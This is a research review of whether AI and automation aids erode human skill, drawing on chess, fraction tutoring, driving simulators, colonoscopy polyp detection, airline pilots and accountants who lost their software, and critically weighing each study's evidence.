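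INSEAD Knowledge reports that the harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but manageable for the player. Asking for help with very easy or very hard problems had little effect. This fits the idea of displaced effort, because a player loses little by seeing a move they would have found at once or would never have found. However, players chose when to press the button, so this finding is less certain than the overall difference between the groups. Disabling the button in randomly chosen positions would be a better test.

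The two business schools' articles give opposite advice based on this result. INSEAD's recommends limiting help on suitably difficult problems and allowing it freely elsewhere, while Wharton's suggests giving help only on those problems. INSEAD's is the better interpretation if "help" means revealing the answer. But an alert that leaves the player to find the move may well be most useful on those problems.

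The participants knew they were relying on the button too much. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". Many said it made training less rewarding. Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, the largest share of the button group, 40 percent, chose to have no tips at all. Those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger players lost no less than weaker ones.

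*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) offers a possible explanation for wanting fewer options. If resisting temptation takes effort, a tempting AI tool can make people worse off even when they never use it. Normally an extra option can't hurt people, because they can ignore it. The paper's model is about researchers choosing between short and long projects, and it also allows for cases in which AI increases learning.

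### Feedback on how much people hand over

The chess players used the button even though they knew in general that it was harmful. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific reminder, called metacognitive feedback because it prompts people to think about their own thinking. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. A control group had no AI, and the others had a chatbot that gave only guidance unless they explicitly asked for an answer. Every number the chatbot gave in the researchers' final checks before the experiment was correct.

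After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. The message contained no instruction to ask for less help. A chart showed how much of the work they had done themselves. The researchers also tested a points scheme, in which the points had no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

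| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Practice problems solved | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points scheme | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The feedback reduced requests for full answers and raised scores on the final problems without lowering performance during practice. But the evidence is not strong, because the improvement in final scores passed the planned one-sided test (p = 0.03) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

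It is also unclear how the feedback worked. It reduced requests for full answers by about half a problem per person, which seems too little extra practice to raise final scores by 5 or 6 points. Perhaps the messages also made people work more carefully, or the true effect is smaller than measured. People who got the feedback were no better at predicting their own scores, which counts against the idea that it gave them a more accurate view of what they knew.

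The points scheme made people use the chatbot less overall but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve final scores. Cutting help does not by itself produce learning. A hint can keep someone working on a problem they would otherwise get wrong.

The feedback also had little harm to prevent, because the group with the chatbot alone scored only 3 points below the control group, a difference well within chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for an answer discouraged people from doing so. Only 39 percent of the chatbot-only group ever did, whereas most of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment mainly asked for answers. It may also have helped that everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, and that the chatbot users knew from the start that they would have to work without it later.

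### A driving assistant that chooses what to practise

A chatbot can leave the next step to its user, but an assistant that helps steer a car has to act continuously. In ordinary shared control, the car follows a blend of the learner's steering and an expert program's, so the learner may take a corner well without knowing how much they contributed. *Proximal State Nudging* presents a method that instead guides learners towards situations where they have the most to learn.

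The method scores each situation, such as entering a bend at a certain speed and position, by how much help improves the expected result:

learnability = expected result with help − expected result without help

An easy stretch of road gets a low score because the learner can drive it alone. A hopeless skid also gets a low score, because help makes little difference. The program converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, compares several possible paths and picks the one with the best combination of learnability and driving performance, weighted equally. It also gives less help where learnability is high:

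help = usual help × (1 − learnability)

If the program normally supplies 80 percent of the control and a bend has a learnability of 0.75, it supplies only 20 percent there.

The score measures how much help improves the result, not how much a person will learn. If an assistant could rescue the car from any skid, the score would be highest wherever the learner drove worst, even in situations far too hard to learn from. Therefore, the method can identify suitably difficult situations only if the assistant is imperfect.

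The researchers first tried the method on simulated learners landing a spacecraft, where it led to better unaided landings than practice alone or other kinds of shared control. They then tested it on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator, using learnability estimates made in advance from other novices' driving. The program could respond to a driver's speed and position, but its learnability estimates did not change as that driver improved.

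In the racing test, 30 people drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. Ten practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten without help. Lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary shared control, though such a ratio can be large because the smaller gain is close to zero. People who practised alone improved their lap times the most. But those who used the new method improved more in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's driving, and they had about half as many collisions during practice as people who drove alone.

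The other 30 people learned to park between two cars. After four practice attempts, they parked alone from a familiar starting angle and then, to test transfer, from a new one. The new method's advantage was clear mainly from the new angle, where people who had practiced with it improved more than seven times as much as those who had practiced with ordinary shared control. During practice, people using the new method had fewer collisions than those who parked alone but more than those using ordinary shared control.

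These results are promising, but each group had ten people and the researchers tested everyone right after practice. A retention test could show whether the new method's benefits last. Although the paper presents its method as a way to reduce "skill atrophy", the participants were still learning, so any harm from ordinary shared control was a failure to acquire skill.

### Making people work alone first

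A simpler proposal for keeping people making an effort is to delay the help, but the available experiments give it little support. Wu and colleagues suggest a delay after their second puzzle experiment, along with encouraging people to try first, and Knowledge at Wharton proposes a 30-second wait before a hint.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a paid test. One group had only the text, another had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. All of them took the test without the text or the tutor. Students with constant access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait did not score significantly higher, although the researchers had predicted that waiting would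 help.

The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the experiment doesn't show that waiting is harmful. Students with constant access used the tutor gradually, while those who had waited sent many questions at once as soon as it became available. The students had no exercises for the tutor to solve, unlike people practising fractions, so early access gave them less opportunity to avoid the work.

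A person's skill may also affect whether they benefit from controlling the help. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week experiments with physics students. Compulsory AI hints improved the results of low achievers, while help that students could request freely improved those of high achievers. In the chess experiment, by contrast, skill gave no protection. The physics results come from subgroups in two separate experiments, so they do not directly compare the two kinds of control for the same kind of student.

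### What each design measures and what it costs

An assist-as-needed robot adjusts its help according to the person's movement error, and a rule like Emken and colleagues' reduces that help faster than the person's effort fades. The chess platform instead identifies important positions on the board. The driving assistant bases its help on a prediction of how much that help would improve the result. Maier and colleagues' system lets people decide how much help to get and records what they ask for.

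Of these, requests come closest to measuring effort, since someone who asks for the full answer has probably stopped working on the problem. But they don't identify someone who guesses without asking for anything. The alerts and the driving assistant, like Emken and colleagues' robot, could respond in much the same way to a learner who has given up as to one who is struggling.

Leaving work to the person usually makes immediate performance worse. Emken and colleagues' robot stopped helping completely only once it tolerated small errors. Chess players without the button did worse in their early training games, and drivers learning to park had more collisions than they would have had with ordinary shared control. The feedback on chatbot use was the exception, with no visible drop in performance during practice. Whether worse performance is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does.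 Losing a practice game does almost none, but a learner on a real road needs enough help to avoid a crash, even if it slows their learning.

### Comparison with practice without AI

Most of these designs have only been shown to avoid a loss of skill. People who got feedback on their chatbot use scored 67 percent on the final problems, compared with 65 percent for those who had no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guided mathematics tutor tested by Bastani and colleagues also only matched practice without AI. Practice with the driving assistant led to better results than solo practice on some measures but worse results on lap time.

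Like Fischer and colleagues' tutor, a design tested by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* did better than study without AI. They asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. Some participants had an AI that explained why its choice was better than the one a layperson would probably make. In a later test without help, these participants chose correctly 47 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people who had never had AI and 39 percent for people whose AI had justified only its own choice.

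The comparison with a likely mistake did not reduce people's accuracy while they had help. People who had to choose before they saw the AI's explanation gained no further benefit and scored 43 percent in the later test. The AI was designed to be right only 71 percent of the time, so the experiment did not study an assistant that works correctly. The later test also took place in the same session.

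In both of these successful experiments, the AI explained something that people did not already know, as it did for Contractor and Reyes's students. This may be why the better designs for fractions and school mathematics, where people were practising methods they had already seen, have only matched practice without AI. The chess platform could be a good test, because players must find the move themselves after an alert and then get feedback explaining what they missed. Randomly assigning some players to the same games without tips would show whether that combination teaches more than practice alone.

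## Colonoscopy with and without AI detection

Most of the people in these experiments were still learning a skill or practised it for only a short time, so the results provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence because some experienced doctors now examine patients with AI on certain days and without it on others, and their clinics have records from before they introduced the software.

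### Why colonoscopy suits the question

During a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the colon and looks for growths while slowly pulling it back. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live image and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. A clinic can switch the software off and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

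Clinics also routinely record each doctor's adenoma detection rate. A laboratory examines the tissue that doctors remove, so the rate does not depend on their opinion alone. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later.

The adenoma detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a doctor's rate can fall simply because the patients have changed. Finding one tiny adenoma in a patient also raises the rate as much as finding several large ones. The software also misses some polyps and marks some normal tissue, so colonoscopy doesn't show the effect of correct help alone.

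### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics were in a trial that automatically switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the doctors regularly worked both with and without it.

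The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before each clinic introduced the software and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex, age group and warning symptoms.

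Other measures did not change significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.07). This drop of about a fifth is proportionally the same as the fall in the detection rate, so it supports the main result more than it contradicts it. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers were so rare that the study could easily have missed a substantial change in either.

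In the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Ahmad, a University College London doctor who did not work on the study, calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. That description is fair if "evidence" does not mean proof, because several other things changed when the software arrived.

### Other explanations for the fall

Between the two periods, the share of men among the patients rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised the detection rate, and the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones, so even a 5-point drop in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by only about 1 point. Age and sex therefore explain little of the fall, but patients may have differed in ways the clinics did not record.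 The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which left clinics free to examine more people from their waiting lists. This makes differences between the patients in the two periods more likely. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the extra patients had less urgent problems, they may also have had fewer adenomas.

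The results with AI fit this explanation. In the second period, doctors using the software had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, down from 28.4 percent without it in the first period. Healthier patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. But the rates could also have fallen because doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the software only partly made up for it.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the colon as they pulled the camera back. Doctors who take longer tend to find more. If the doctors in the study had hurried to get through more patients, their detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill.

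Zhou also finds it unclear whether the trial randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI in the second period. This matters less than it may seem, because random assignment would make the patients examined with and without AI in that period comparable with each other, but not with patients from the first period.

The fall also varied between clinics. Detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the clinic with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent at the clinic with the lowest. Leaving out the clinic with the largest fall reduces the overall drop to 4.5 points, which would narrowly miss statistical significance (p = 0.08). Discarding that clinic because of its result would be unfair, but the strength of the finding depends heavily on including it.

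Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at clinics with high starting rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it explains the overall fall poorly, since clinics with unusually low starting rates should also have seen them rise, and none did.

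The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more, so the difference may be due to where the doctors worked, which patients they saw, or luck.

In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed it to generate hypotheses and that better studies must determine whether the effect is real. They also agree with one critic that the loss might have been larger if they had counted sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer and take more concentration to spot. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this shift need not be harmful.

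### Lost ability or lost attention

If the Polish doctors did get worse, it was after little use of AI. On average, each performed about 39 of the AI-assisted colonoscopies in the study. Including the 100 excluded procedures at each clinic raises the average to at most about 60, although some doctors may also have used the software on other patients the study left out. This seems too little use to weaken a skill built up over more than 2,000 procedures.

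A drop in attention is more plausible. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box might search less actively when it is off. This would be a loss of effort more than of ability, similar to the slacking seen with rehabilitation robots, and it might disappear quickly once the doctor stopped using the software.

*The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence that polyp detection software changes how people search. The study tracked the eye movements of 21 people, about half of them experienced in endoscopy, watching 29 short colonoscopy videos. Everyone watched them twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's detection boxes and once without. With the boxes, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 centimetres. In videos with no polyp, where viewers had to keep searching,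 it fell from 369 to 330 centimetres.

Troya and colleagues suspect that viewers moved their eyes less with the software because they were waiting for a box. But the viewers found just as many polyps with the software as without it, a median of 16 out of 17. They were also no faster with it, although it typically marked a polyp after 1.2 seconds and they took about 3 seconds to respond. The boxes led them to mistake normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four.

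The experiment measured people's gaze only during short viewing sessions. The narrower search could explain the Polish result only if it continued after doctors switched the software off, which Troya and colleagues did not test. Researchers could test this by tracking doctors' eyes during unaided colonoscopies before and after several months of using AI.

Less eye movement also does not always mean worse detection. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* reports that slow eye movements predicted better detection, perhaps because doctors whose gaze jumps across the screen can pass over a small growth too quickly to notice it. Where doctors look may matter more than how far their eyes move. GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial in which 18 endoscopists examined some patients with a system that guided their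 gaze towards the edges of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3 percent of these patients, compared with 39.2 percent of the control group. Detection software could reduce detection if it draws attention away from the edges, but less total eye movement does not show that this happens.

### Three years of use in Japan

A longer study found no sign of deskilling. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

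The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also divided the doctors by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before they began using the software, and tracked each group's detection over time on a running chart. In colonoscopies without AI, detection improved in the stronger group and did not change significantly in the weaker one.

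An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong, because every doctor had access to AI. Doctors may improve over three years through practice, better equipment or feedback on their results, so they could have ended up better than they started even if AI had slowed that improvement. The editorial also notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

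The study is some evidence against a large and lasting loss. If working with AI generally cut doctors' unaided detection by a fifth, as in Poland, other factors would have had to improve detection considerably to hide the loss for three years.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different concern about the Japanese results. They report that invasive cancer was more common in the group without AI (1.8 percent) than in the group with it (0.7 percent), and suggest that the software distracted doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones.

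These percentages are misleading if read as shares of patients. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which would be 1.3 and 0.7 percent of the 2,356 patients in each group. The published percentages fit these numbers only if they are shares of all the growths doctors found. If so, the extra small growths found with AI made the cancers look rarer. The same applies to high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind. Their numbers were nearly equal, at 79 without AI and 72 with it, although Henry and East describe them as significantly more common without AI.

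The difference in cancers remains, but doctors using AI are unlikely to have overlooked them. Okumura and colleagues point out that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough to see without help. They think the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching missed. If so, the matching may also have missed other differences that affected the detection rates.

### A Norwegian trial that took the software away

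In Poland and Japan, doctors kept using AI for some patients while researchers measured their work without it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) instead gave 13 Norwegian doctors the software for a period and then removed it. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more. Together they carried out 5,013 procedures at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025.

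Pedersen and colleagues measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result. The measure depends on the doctor's estimate of a polyp's size, so it is less reliable than the adenoma detection rate, but it also counts serrated growths.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
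|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their detection rate seems to have stayed above its starting level, but mostly because doctors who had started with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer in the final phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8 percent. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent interval 0.79 to 1.34). This figure does not allow for changes in the patients, who tended to be older in the final phase and so more likely to have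 polyps.

These doctors were also gaining experience, as their final-phase colonoscopies took place an average of 17 months after those in the first phase. That practice could have hidden a small loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant improvement over time.

The experienced doctors give a better test of deskilling because they had less left to learn. Their rate fell by about 1 point between the first and last phases, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as Poland's is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. These doctors had each performed an average of 181 colonoscopies with AI, several times as many as the Polish doctors had.

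However, the software did not improve the experienced doctors' results even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Any doctors who ignored the software would have been unlikely to become dependent on it.

### Learning colonoscopy with AI

New doctors who train with AI may never acquire a skill that experienced doctors can lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked for this effect in six new endoscopists at one Polish centre, three trained with detection software and three without. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI.

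The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5 percent, compared with 7.1 percent. They also seem to have inspected the colon for about a minute longer, although withdrawal times were missing for 38 percent of patients. Because the comparison covers 1,000 unaided procedures per doctor, the advantage is unlikely to be a brief after-effect of training.

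Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent alerts, even the false ones, taught trainees to inspect the colon carefully. This is possible, because a box shows a trainee where to look but the trainee must still judge what is there, much as players alerted by the chess platform still had to find the move.

But the study effectively compares three trainees in the AI group with three others. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is calculated as if the 6,000 patients were independent, although the results depend heavily on which doctor each patient saw. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. The six doctors were not randomly assigned to their training and had different mentors. One especially careful trainee in the AI group could have produced much of the difference.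 The study shows that people can become good endoscopists while training with AI, but it doesn't show whether AI made them better.

### Why the results differ

Timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish researchers tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days, whereas many of the Norwegian tests took place weeks or months after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. This fits reduced attention as a cause but does not explain the Japanese results, because those doctors also kept switching between AI and unaided work. They may have adapted to the switching over three years, or improvement from practice may have outweighed the loss.

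Experience does not account for the difference between Poland and Norway, since the experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss either. Starting detection rates are not a consistent explanation, because in Poland detection fell most at the clinics with the highest starting rates, while in Japan the doctors with the highest starting rates improved.

Chance may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, and the ratio for experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93. A direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference is not statistically significant. Both results are compatible with a modest loss, and the Norwegian result is also compatible with no loss.

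In a reply to Henry and East, Okumura says that differences in study length, participants and methods prevent a firm conclusion. Besides the two Polish studies, Okumura cites a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues (2025) of the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI. Such studies depend on existing records, so changes in patients and working conditions can affect their results too.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the Polish finding a "signal" that needs confirmation. That is reasonable, but Sánchez describes the finding as the only direct evidence on the question and overlooks the Japanese and Norwegian studies. Together, those studies make a lasting loss of the size reported in Poland unlikely, though a smaller or temporary loss remains possible.

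### Trials whose control groups use AI on other days

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the software could look more helpful in trials than it is. In many trials, the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that using AI may make these doctors less effective with patients in the control group. The gap between the groups would then reflect both the help AI gives and the harm it does to doctors' unaided work.

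In the months after the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with AI and 22.4 percent without it. A trial confined to those months would estimate a benefit of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. But before the software arrived, doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients, about 3 points more than they later found with AI. If the patients in the two periods were similar, introducing the software would have made detection worse overall, even though doctors then found adenomas in more patients with it on than with it off.

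Skill loss could make the benefit of AI look much larger in published trials. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not. If using AI had lowered every control group's rate by 6 points, only 2 points of the 8-point difference would be a real improvement over ordinary practice. This assumption is extreme because it applies the uncertain Polish result to every trial.

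Zhou objects that the argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who examined each trial's control patients had used AI before. Even if they had, the trials could still correctly show that doctors who already use AI should keep using it, and would overstate the benefit only for clinics that have not yet adopted it.

The Norwegian trial avoids the problem by comparing doctors' AI-assisted work with their own results from before they had the software. The less experienced doctors improved with AI, from 31.9 to 39.5 percent, and a weakened control group cannot explain this benefit. After the software was removed, they lost most of the gain, according to an analysis that adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors did not benefit from AI. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues also note that many observational studies have found no improvement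 with AI. If their argument is right, we would expect this from studies that use records from before AI as the comparison, but it could also mean that the software adds little in everyday practice.

A large American study compared colonoscopies from before and after AI became available. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports that the study matched more than 1.5 million patients from 2015–2019 with a similar number from 2022–2025. Adenoma detection was higher in the later period. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between one colonoscopy and the next, was nearly half the earlier rate, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026).

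Using AI could not have weakened doctors' work in the earlier period, so the bias that Budzyń and colleagues describe does not apply. But equipment, screening guidelines and other parts of care also changed between the two periods, and any of these could have improved the results. A fairer test would compare clinics that adopted AI with clinics that did not during the same years, and measure how well doctors at both worked without it.

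## Pilots, accountants and call-centre workers after long use of automation

The longest of the colonoscopy studies followed doctors for three years. Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, and some accountants have left whole tasks to software for years. Call-centre agents at one American company had used an AI assistant for only months, but researchers could see how they worked without it when it broke down.

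### What pilots can still do by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which keeps track of the route and guides the aircraft along it.

The first tests measured how well the pilots controlled the aircraft. In the hardest condition, they set the engine power themselves and flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only 2 of the 16 pilots ever practised this way, although 11 sometimes flew with only the autopilot off.

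Most of them managed well. While descending towards the airport, they left their assigned course once in 48 attempts and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude five times. They had more trouble with speed when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In that phase they were off by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the flight director and automatic engine power. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two conditions, contradicting its table.)

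The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight computer, they had to find their way using radio beacons, which none of them ever practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The serious mistakes came mostly from failing to check the chart and work out what had to happen next.

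Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and fed the pilots false readings. The pilots said something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases. But 12 of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had others that worked. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning.

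These results cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. Navigating by beacon may also simply be harder than holding a course. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, described by Casner and colleagues, is better evidence that the two kinds of skill fade differently. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

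Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills only if they follow what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These results fit the idea, but easily distracted pilots may simply make more errors during the test, even if they were attentive in earlier years. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

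### Why other studies found that hand-flying fades

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or years since flight school.

For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues disabled the autopilot and had 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers land by hand. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers had made 16.6. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licence. The captains' typical deviations from the path were more than twice as large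 as the first officers'.

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016 study partly addressed this problem by including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, so rank is less likely to explain its result.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a course needle at the edge of its dial. Haslbeck and colleagues also measured small deviations, and the licensing limit they used was one dot on the scale. A pilot can therefore become noticeably less precise without making an error that Casner and colleagues would have counted. They too describe the pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty.

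The long-haul results also reflect a lack of practice more than the effects of automation. A pilot who lands three or four times a month would get little practice at landing even in an aircraft with no autopilot. Automation reduces practice further by taking over much of the flying that remains.

Pilots may not notice their skills declining. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they had kept a high level of skill.

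### Rules on manual flying

Aviation rules have long accounted for cognitive skills fading faster than manual ones. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly by instruments after six months.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable. A training rule from the same year required US airlines to add manual flying to their simulator training, including arrivals, departures and flight without reliable airspeed readings. The last of these resembles the failure that brought 15 of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study close to a stall.

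More hand-flying alone may not be enough to maintain pilots' skills. Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director keeps instrument-reading skills sharp, and a pilot who steers by hand along a computer-planned route gets no practice at navigating. They recommend practising navigation and fault diagnosis separately, possibly on inexpensive computer simulators.

### Accountants whose software was taken away

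In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe a Finnish firm that removed a reliable program its accountants had used for years. They studied the firm further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). According to the first paper, the accountants used the program for more than a decade, but according to the second, they used it for seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

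The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years. In Finland, the amount deducted each year can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and accountants must track the difference. The program calculated both amounts, filled in the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The accountants considered it completely dependable. Managers removed it to simplify the firm's computer systems, and its replacement had no special functions for fixed assets.

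The accountants now had to do the calculations in spreadsheets, and several found they no longer knew how. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had been recording the difference between the two sets of deductions. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed, so they hadn't asked for it in the new system. One of them said, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically". The firm had to pay the old program's makers to trace the errors.

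People find it hard to report this kind of skill loss. An accountant who has forgotten how to do a calculation will notice when they try to do it, but one who doesn't know the calculation is needed will hand in the work believing it is complete.

### How complacency and lost skill reinforce each other

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a cycle. People can make a difficult task easier by working through it attentively and gaining skill, but this takes time, while software makes it easier at once. When the software performs well, people become complacent and pay less attention to the steps it carries out, to changes in tax law and to the accuracy of the finished reports. Their skill then declines, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the software more attractive.

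Managers can become complacent too. The firm sent one accountant to outside training and expected that person to teach the others, but did not check what they had learned. One accountant recalled paying little attention in these sessions because the software would handle any new rules. The trained accountant left soon after the firm removed the software, taking much of the remaining knowledge with them.

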